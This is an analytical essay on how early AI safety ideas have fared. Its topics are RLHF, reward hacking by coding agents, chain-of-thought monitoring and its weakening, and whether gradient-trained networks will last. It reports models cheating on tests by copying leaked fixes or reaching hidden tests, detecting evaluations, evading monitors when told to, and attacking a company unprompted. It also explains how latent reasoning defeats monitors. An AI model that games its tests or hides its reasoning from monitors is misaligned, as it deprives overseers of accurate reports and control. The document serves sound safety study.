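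The drift penalty in RLHF looks a little like an impact measure, though the resemblance is mostly mathematical. Amodei and colleagues had suggested using a safe but mediocre policy as the baseline and improving on it. But the drift penalty measures changes in what the model is likely to write, so it can be small for a short, ordinary command that deletes a database.

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of gridworlds, in which a simple agent moved around a small grid of squares. The agent received a visible reward, while the researchers scored it on a hidden measure of what they really wanted, such as not pushing a box into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved. These environments were built for agents that choose between a few movements, so we can learn little from them about a model that writes software. But researchers still compare a visible reward with a hidden measure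 when they evaluate coding agents, by letting the agents see some of the tests for a program and keeping others back.

### Reward hacking, from a boat race to coding agents

In late 2016, OpenAI described a system it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% more than human players on average.

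Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes and isn't just the result of careless mistakes by individual designers. One cause is that a measure may stop tracking the goal when a system optimises it hard. An office that uses more bleach may usually be cleaner, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another cause is that a learned reward can have its own errors, like those that adversarial examples exploit in image classifiers. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex.

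Training coding agents is a modern example of this. Developers take a real bug from an open-source project, give the agent the code from before the fix, and reward it if hidden tests pass. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the project's history sometimes still contains the official fix. An agent that finds and copies this fix earns the same reward as one that works out the answer, so training reinforces both behaviors.

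Moving away from learned reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose rule-based rewards in 2025 partly because they had found that a neural reward model might suffer from reward hacking. Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit with a persuasive answer, but an agent with computer access can look for ways around the rules.

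Measured rates of reward hacking vary so much with the task that a single figure for a model means very little unless the test environment is also given. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps because the agent could see the scoring program in the first set. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0%. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84% of the time on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors.

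Comparisons on the same benchmark are more useful. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful attempts by agents from several generations. They counted a case as reward hacking only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that this bore on its grade. For SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, they found:

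| Model | Tasks with confirmed hacking, out of those compared | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol fits the 2016 prediction. The later fall is harder to interpret. The table covers only tasks that the models passed, and a model that stops cheating may fail a task, which then drops out of its count. This explains only a little of the fall at Anthropic, since Fable 5 hacked 24 of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. But Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the agents in different rows may not have had the same access to the internet or to the projects' history.

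Gui's experiment suggests that some of the tendency remains when there is nothing to gain. Gui gave models hard tasks in an environment that contained no known trace of the answer. Nearly all the models still searched for one on at least some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm the cause.

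Amodei and colleagues also expected that a system that had found an easy way to earn reward would tend to keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) finds something similar in text-based games. Models often needed several games to discover a planted exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. This happened within one long session, whereas the 2016 argument was mainly about learning during training.

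Several remedies from the 2016 list are now ordinary engineering. One was an adversarial reward system that searches for cases where it gives the wrong score. Luo and colleagues report that MiMo-V2.6's developers use a "hack agent" in this way, to probe training environments for leaks before the model trains in them. Another was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that raises an alarm if the system exploits it. The planted exploits in Hack-Verifiable Environments work on the same principle. Anthropic has included a section on reward hacking in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests.

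A third idea was to fix the reward in advance so that the system couldn't influence it. This did badly almost immediately, and essentially the same approach produced the endless rallies in Pong.

None of these remedies is complete. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the route one agent had taken to a hidden test but left a second copy of the test elsewhere. The repair seemed to work when they replayed the original exploit, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent found the other copy.

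### Scalable supervision

The robot in the 2016 example can't ask about every object it picks up, so it has to learn from occasional answers. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever nobody had given a judgement. Christiano and colleagues built this a year later and estimated that it cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand.

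RLHF thus largely solved the problem of people having too little time to evaluate outputs, but it helped much less with tasks that people can't judge well however long they have. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated this in 2020 and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate the work. The AI judges that write out their reasoning are a step in that direction, although in many training recipes they replace human evaluators instead of helping them.

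When the same model writes the answers and grades them, as in DeepSeek V4, its mistakes can reinforce each other. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of proof as valid, it may write such proofs and then give them high rewards. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is robust, and an AI judge can be accurate on some questions. Luo and colleagues had two people label 39 attempts as honest, unearned or reward hacking. Their AI judges matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where the two people agreed. The two people disagreed on the other eight, so human labels don't always provide a clear standard either.

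### Safe exploration

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trying actions, and some actions are dangerous to try even once. An agent that starts with random actions is especially likely to do something disastrous. Demonstrations give it a more sensible starting point. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined demonstrations with human preferences for a different reason. Random play seldom reached situations varied enough for the system to learn much from people's comparisons.

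Every training recipe that puts pretraining and instruction tuning before reinforcement learning now does this on a huge scale. A language model seldom tries random actions because it starts reinforcement learning with a good idea of what a competent person would do.

The model may still competently attempt something nobody wanted. Luo and colleagues cite a DeepSeek report of agents that looked for answers through unintended routes during training. DeepSeek then restricted which files and network connections the agents could reach. This is the same precaution as letting the robot practise in a room with no electrical outlets, and it depends on the developers having found every route they need to block.

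### Distributional shift

Pretraining has reduced this problem by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger model on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts alone, and it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in languages other than English, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English.

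RLHF also created a new case of the same problem. As the language model improves, the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones people compared to train it. The drift penalty and new comparisons both limit this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers of production systems repeatedly update their preference data and reward models, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues recommended after their Pong experiments.

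The 2016 list did not emphasise the shift between testing and use. Anthropic's system card covers attempts to measure and suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, and Gui saw some models recognise that they were in a benchmark while still trying to cheat. More examples might help a robot that fails on a factory floor because it has met something unfamiliar, but they would not necessarily help a model that behaves differently in tests, since it may understand both settings well.

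### Whether RLHF counts as evidence

RLHF is the strongest example of early safety work that lasted, but it also helped to build the systems it was meant to make safe. It turned models that continued text into assistants that people wanted to use. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, which shows how much commercial value this change had. Companies would have had good reason to keep RLHF even if they had no interest in safety, so its survival may show only that useful product features last.

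We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose we start undecided about whether safety methods generally survive changes in AI design. A method that also improves the product might have a 95% chance of survival if they do and an 80% chance if they don't. Seeing it survive should raise our confidence only from 50% to 54%. For a method with little commercial value, such as an impact measure, the chances might be 60% and 10%. Seeing that method fall out of use should lower our confidence from 50% to about 31%, a much larger change.

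The objection goes too far if it treats RLHF's success as circular. Christiano and colleagues developed the method on robots and video games, before anyone had built a large pretrained language model, and RLHF did not cause the move to transformers or to pretraining. It worked on a design its inventors had not planned for, and a method has to work before a company can profit from it. Commercial demand does explain why developers adopted RLHF so widely and spent so much on making it work.

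Reward hacking is better evidence, because commercial appeal does not make a prediction come true. The evidence is still not fully independent, since systems hack rewards only if developers train them on rewards, and RLHF probably helped make reinforcement learning a normal stage in training language models. But researchers who had read the 2016 list would have known to look for reward hacking when coding agents arrived, even if they had guessed nothing about the agents' architecture.

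## Reasoning models and the monitoring of written reasoning

The kind of training that led coding agents to exploit tests also taught language models to write out their reasoning before they act. Safety researchers can read that reasoning, and they had almost nothing like it in 2016. In 2026, reading it was OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment training had worked.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

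A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check and sample several worked solutions to each one. They then raise the probability of the solutions that score above the group's average and lower the probability of the others.

Raschka illustrates such reasoning with a small puzzle, which is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. Suppose a model makes four attempts. In the first, it tries 5 and 5, notices that they multiply to 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. The other attempts check only the sum, and answer 5 and 5, 4 and 6, and 2 and 8. The program gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average:

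$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

That is 0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the whole text of an attempt, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes it when given problem $x$. The sign is positive because the update aims to raise a score instead of lowering a loss. Suppose a single parameter $z$ makes the model check both conditions with probability $\sigma(z)$, and the model succeeds only when it does. If that probability starts at 25%, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises it to about 29%. Real recipes add refinements, such as dividing each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards.

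If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened to the model whose search queries were all malformed.

The program checks only the final answer, so the false start with 5 and 5 gets the same credit as the step that corrected it. Nobody rewards the reasoning before the answer for sounding sensible or polite.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this kind of training to mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with parameters that anyone could download, and published its training method, which used group averages.

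People had been prompting models to work step by step since 2022. Training on checked answers made the steps much more useful, so a model's ability came to depend on how much computation it used while answering as well as on its training. Neither the prompting nor the training required a new architecture. A transformer with 100 layers runs them one after another to produce each token. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, each building on the last, the chain of calculation can be up to 100,000 layers long.

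### Why reading the reasoning can work

AlexNet turned pixels into a label, and DeepMind's Atari programs turned them into joystick moves. Neither produced text along the way, so researchers could only watch what these systems did or try to interpret their activations.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for a third option, in which a monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. People or programs can then block an action or look at it more closely. The paper, written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons to expect this to work.

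The stronger reason is that a transformer must write down intermediate results to do hard tasks. Information flows from its earlier layers to its later ones, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token of text. Suppose a calculation needs 300 steps in sequence and each layer can do one. A model with 100 layers must then write down an intermediate result at least twice. This shows only that the text contains something the model used. People can usually understand the text because models pretrained on human writing strongly tend to use words in their normal senses.

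Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could have left unwritten. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Monitoring that relies on this tendency can catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but training could change the tendency.

Both reasons also depend on how developers treat the text. Ordinary chatbots can reason step by step, but their developers grade everything they write, which creates pressure for the steps to look harmless. When a reasoning model is graded only on its final answers, its steps face no such direct pressure. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users when it shipped o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the text from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to prevent rivals from copying it.

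The argument therefore needs several design assumptions, and Korbak and colleagues also described what might end each of them:

| Design assumption | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Hard tasks must pass through text | Architectures that do more of the work in hidden vectors |
| The text keeps its ordinary meaning | Much more reinforcement learning, with less human-written data |
| Training does not reward reasoning for looking good | Grading the reasoning, or grading final answers written by the same parameters |
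| The worst harms require long reasoning | Models that can do more without writing, or that people trust with high-stakes tasks |

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that the last assumption is uncertain, because the most serious harms may not need difficult reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states the dependence on design as a requirement. The most advanced AI systems "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought", or developers will need another model that can translate the systems' reasoning into readable text.

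In practice, monitoring worked well at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of bad cases flagged} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

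A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

The reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*).

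### Signs of weakening in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI published the results of telling 13 reasoning models to write their reasoning in particular ways. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and many detected that they were failing but still could not comply. This is reassuring because a model that cannot control how it writes its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either.

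About six months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of the test for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the results undermined that reassurance. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning.

AISI also measured how much Astra could do without written reasoning. On competition maths problems, its success rate fell to 50% when problems took humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, but the gap is more than eightfold, so even a large overestimate would leave it ahead of Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how easy it is to monitor overall.

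OpenAI did test that itself and found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, most of the difference disappeared, though in a few settings Astra's reasoning remained less faithful or less clear. Astra's actions alone were easier to judge than Sol's, but monitors that saw everything still generally did worse on Astra.

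OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. So Korbak and colleagues' central argument still seems to hold for tasks that are hard enough. But fewer tasks are that hard, because a model may not need to write out the steps for a task that its predecessor could only do by writing them out.

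Pachocki and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They tracked two proxies for monitorability through the stages of building a model: the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and control over the reasoning text. The first improved with lower pretraining loss and some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. They call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

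If that is right, falling pretraining loss is making a model's written reasoning less useful to monitor. This fall is the most stable part of frontier AI: developers have lowered the loss through every change of architecture and have every reason to continue. Monitoring could therefore become much less useful even if developers keep training transformers in the same stages as o1. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' pretraining loss relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

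Pachocki's essay gives another cause, a change in how people use the models. In 2024, a model's reasoning was mostly separate from the messages it sent. Agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so leaving the reasoning unsupervised is getting harder. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

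Like OpenAI, AISI has reported this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in AISI's tests of frontier models before release that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", although AISI had warned in May that this was likely. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters all the more because nobody can yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended.

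However, some evidence suggests that small lapses do not make written reasoning useless for monitoring. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, contrary to the third assumption in the table, and found no clear harm to monitoring. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

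Developers may also be able to train for readable reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning $C$. Suppose half of a model's answers to some set of requests are unsafe, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer will be unsafe. If the reasoning always lets a reader predict this with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The training does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one.

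Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and it made all three easier to monitor. It also helped somewhat with models that had not been degraded. This is promising, but the method works by changing a model's habit of writing out its reasoning. A model that can do a task without text would still not need to write any, and later training could remove the habit.

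### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The first assumption does not hold for some architectures. An ordinary model ends each pass with a vector, $h_t$, uses it to choose one token, and starts the next pass from that token's embedding, $\text{embed}(\text{token}_t)$. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut, which skips the token during reasoning and uses $h_t$ itself as the next input.

One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, although a network would not use all of them. Passing vectors between steps appeals to developers because less information is lost, but it leaves no written reasoning for safety monitors to read. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The method beat written reasoning on logic puzzles that needed planning, but did worse on school maths.

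Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, do more work before each token instead. Raschka describes one that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the input into a vector $e$, a shared group of four layers $R$ runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. Each loop computes

$$s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i)$$

A token passes through 36 layers with 8 loops and 260 layers with 64 loops. The number of loops varied during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Performance mostly levelled off after about eight loops on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, but continued to improve on maths and programming.

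A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but it can do more computation between written tokens, so a task has to be harder before the model needs to write any reasoning down. Coconut, by contrast, can carry out a chain of reasoning of any length without writing text.

A design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, falls between the two. It writes tokens as usual but also passes the previous token's final vector into the next step. Raschka reports that a small pretrained model with this design wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. A monitor would still have plenty of text to read, but the text would no longer be the only way to carry information from one step to the next.

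There are signs that looping has reached frontier models. GLM-5.4 uses it, and the technology publication The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra does too. OpenAI has not officially confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that did not depend on such changes. No frontier developer is known to use anything like Coconut.

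Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on a common technical standard.

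Raschka doubts that looping caused Astra's reasoning to be less informative. More capable models make fewer false starts and so write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, and few people would call Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. The depth limit Pachocki gives also makes it unlikely that looping explains most of the jump from 3.6 minutes to 30.9. But Sol and Astra also differ in pretraining and later training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects.

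The pressure on developers to go further depends on how much computing power looping saves. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, which held the computation per token, the number of parameters and the memory for earlier tokens roughly equal. In that comparison, looping saved about 7% to 18% of training compute. If the lower figures are right, developers would give up fairly little by agreeing to limit looping, and the agreement would be easier to keep.

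### A useful tool that may not last

Early safety research did not prepare for this tool, and probably could not have. Studying a model's written reasoning requires a model that reasons in writing, and nobody had a good one in 2016. This is one of the losses Ord described, in which early researchers lack later tools that would make their work much easier. Pachocki notes that both RLHF and the monitoring of reasoning came out of general progress in AI, which suggests that some of the best safety methods will not be available for study until the systems they apply to are close to being built.

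Early work may still have helped by producing people who recognised the opportunity. Pachocki says OpenAI understood the potential of monitoring while it was developing its first reasoning models, and it made the rule against supervising the reasoning before there were any products to disrupt. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on impact measures in 2018, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. As far as anyone knows, impact measures never reached frontier models, but her experience carried over to monitoring, which did. One career is weak evidence, but this is the kind of benefit Ord expected from early investment in people.

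Research on written reasoning depends on a feature that appeared in 2024 and was visibly weakening by 2026. A short-lived method can still be the better choice if the most dangerous systems arrive while it works, but it may be useless if they arrive in 2038, Ord's median date. Cotton-Barratt's argument for working on the near scenario applies almost unchanged, since only people working now can use the method while it lasts.

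Some of this research should remain useful even if models stop producing readable reasoning. The score that multiplies two rates works for any monitor, including one that reads activations, and researchers can repeat the maths test without written reasoning on any model that answers questions. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors trained on its internal activity. If that works, many of the examples needed to train and check the replacement will have come from the years when the reasoning was still readable.

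## Whether gradient-trained networks will remain the frontier design

Gradient descent has lasted much longer than readable reasoning, so research that requires only a gradient-trained network seems safer to invest in. How much safer depends on how long developers keep using gradient descent.

### What the record alone supports

Laplace's rule of succession gives a forecast from a track record and nothing else. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance $q$ of bringing a change, and that all values of $q$ from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at the start. After $n$ years without a change, the chance of none in the next $m$ years is

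$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+m}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n}\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Networks trained by gradient descent have led for 14 years, from 2012 to 2026. The rule therefore gives them a 15/20 (75%) chance of leading for another five years and a 15/25 (60%) chance of leading for another ten.

Scott Alexander gets almost the same answer in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long in the future as they already have. He counts 16 years since modern deep learning began, so his median estimate for another change that large is 16 years from now, with a 25% chance of one within five. For a change as large as the transformer, his median is nine years, with a 25% chance within three.

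Forecasts from Laplace's rule depend on its starting assumption about $q$, which seems too pessimistic here. In 2012, with no record to go on, the rule would have given gradient-trained networks a 1 in 15 chance of lasting until 2026. Someone who already thought the frontier design changed about once every 30 years might have started in 2012 as if 29 years had passed without a change. That person would now give gradient-trained networks a 90% chance of lasting another five years and an 81% chance of lasting another ten.

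The start date is also chosen with hindsight, since a count that starts just after the last big change will find a quiet period. One way to correct for this is to count from 1956, when AI got its name, and include the changes since then. People disagree about how many times the leading approach has changed in that time, so the table covers both two changes and four.

| Record | No change for 5 years | No change for 10 years |
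|---|---|---|
| Gradient-trained networks, from 2012 | 75% | 60% |
| The same, from 2015, when they also led in translation | 71% | 55% |
| All of AI from 1956, with two changes | 81% | 67% |
| All of AI from 1956, with four changes | 70% | 51% |
| Transformers, from 2017 | 67% | 50% |

Changing the start date moves the five-year figure by about ten points at most. A bigger problem is that every row depends on the assumption that a future year is equivalent to a past one. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so research may not keep its old pace.

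### Gauthier's list after eight years

In 2018 Gauthier listed nine assumptions behind machine learning and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. The table compares Krakovna and Leike's judgements from that year with frontier systems in 2026, as far as developers have described them.

| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike, 2018 | Frontier systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system, then deploy it | Useful for prototypes, easy to go beyond | Mostly holds |
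| Reinforcement learning, in discrete time steps | Would be very surprised if general AI did not fit the broad framework | Holds |
| Data come from a fixed source, as independent samples | Useful for prototypes, easy to go beyond | Holds roughly in pretraining, fails in reinforcement learning |
| The system picks from a discrete set of actions | Relied on it heavily, without strongly expecting it to last | Holds |
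| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | Unsure what it meant | Fails for agents that use computers |
| Learning by gradients or other local search | Work on objectives does not depend on it | Holds |
| A fixed number of parameters, however much data there is | Work on objectives does not depend on it | Holds |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Disagreed about how much they relied on it | Depends on the reading |
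| Probabilistic inference as the framework for learning | Unsure what the alternative would be | Holds loosely |

MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft AI (2026) built from scratch, fits the first two rows well. Its developers pretrained it and then ran reinforcement learning for many thousands of steps. The first row describes current models somewhat less well than it used to, because they now learn a lot from the text in their context. But a million-token context would hold only 25 days of experience for someone who took in 40,000 tokens a day, and learning from context doesn't change the model's parameters.

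Of the assumptions that Krakovna and Leike relied on heavily, discrete actions were the only one they did not strongly expect to last. This assumption has held up well because a language model acts by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary, though a model that reasoned in hidden vectors, as Coconut does, would partly break it. The assumption that designers specify the actions has held up worst. Developers still fix the list of tokens, but an agent can combine tokens into a program that nobody foresaw and then run it.

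Such a list is hard to score because people can read the same row differently. Krakovna took the row on separate tasks to mean training a system from scratch for one specific task, which frontier developers no longer do. Leike took it to mean that the system has some objective, possibly one as broad as maximising human approval, and developers still train with objectives.

One assumption has clearly failed and a few others have weakened. That doesn't refute Gauthier, who spoke of decades. If half of his nine assumptions were to fail at a steady rate over 20 years, about two would have failed by now, which is close to what happened. His list also left out pretraining on huge amounts of text, which is probably the most important change in how frontier systems are trained since he wrote it.

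### Wagers, markets and a survey

Most public forecasts concern the transformer rather than gradient descent. Frankle, who backs the transformer, has a bet with Rush that comes due on 1 January 2027. The bet predates ChatGPT, as it appears in the October 2022 show notes for an interview with Rush on the CS224U podcast, *Podcast episode* (2022).

With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks likely to win unless the judges read "Transformer-like" very strictly. The 98% forecast on Metaculus supports this, though only 19 people contributed to it. On Manifold, where the odds were lower, one trader sold a position against the transformer because researchers seemed to be giving up the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning. If that trader is right, the architecture is lasting partly because researchers have found easier gains elsewhere.

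Forecasters are less confident over a longer horizon. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has stood at 44%. Under its rules, a model counts as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Kimi K3 would qualify, since all 93 of its mixing layers use ordinary or linear attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra would qualify only if its Mamba layers count as a variant of attention, which is arguable because the two are mathematically close. The other 56% therefore includes some models that today's researchers would find quite familiar.

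Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told students he bets there is an undiscovered architecture that will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Dubach quotes him in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* and thinks the evidence supports him, since researchers have proved that some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that more data or computing power cannot remove. Even if Altman is right, developers could still train the new architecture with gradient descent, as they did both LSTMs and transformers.

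Researchers have been more doubtful about the current approach than traders in these markets are about the transformer's next few weeks. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates most of what reasoning models have achieved. It also doesn't establish what respondents thought was missing, and some possibilities, such as a new training objective or better memory, would be compatible with gradient descent.

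### The case for a break

Yann LeCun objects that language models learn from text, which contains little of what an animal learns by watching the world. In a 2022 position paper he proposed a system that predicts what will happen next in an abstract representation of a scene, so that it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on such models. His design would replace the training objective and much of the architecture, but it would still be a gradient-trained network, because he assumes that its modules are differentiable and gradients can pass from one to another.

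LeCun has also argued that mistakes in generated text compound. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of putting the answer beyond recovery, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, that probability is less than 1 in 20,000. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they often detect a mistake and go back. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with about 17 million lines of formal code. A proof checker can catch errors in such work, so LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks without a comparable check.

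Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, complains that language models imitate what people have written and stop learning once developers release them. He wants agents that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. Randomly resetting a small share of little-used units during training prevented this, and the researchers concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough to keep a network learning.

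Backpropagation still did most of the training in the repaired networks, so a system built this way would probably still count as gradient-trained. But it would end the separation between training and use, which a lot of safety practice depends on. When developers test a model before release, they assume that the copy people use next month will have the same parameters.

Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI is the most likely of these successors to do without gradient descent, because nobody knows whether the brain's learning rule resembles it. Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. In the companion essay to *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that it would take very little research to get from a version that looked unimpressive to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

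### The case for continuity, and AI that does the research

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and it works. This is a decent argument for networks but a weaker one for gradient descent, because we know so little about the brain's learning rule.

His commercial argument is stronger. New approaches have caught on when an old one stopped improving with more computing power. Language models are still improving this way, so frontier companies have little reason to risk a large training run on something else. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. An audience member at Krakovna and Leike's session made the related point that if there are many ways to build general AI, the one that already has the most money and people behind it will probably get there first.

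Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. In 2025 he saw a backlog of improvements to reasoning models that needed no new ideas. The main difference between o1-preview and o3, for example, was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. This step was obvious but still took months. McGrew and Altman don't necessarily disagree, since a much better architecture could be a large gain without being necessary for AGI.

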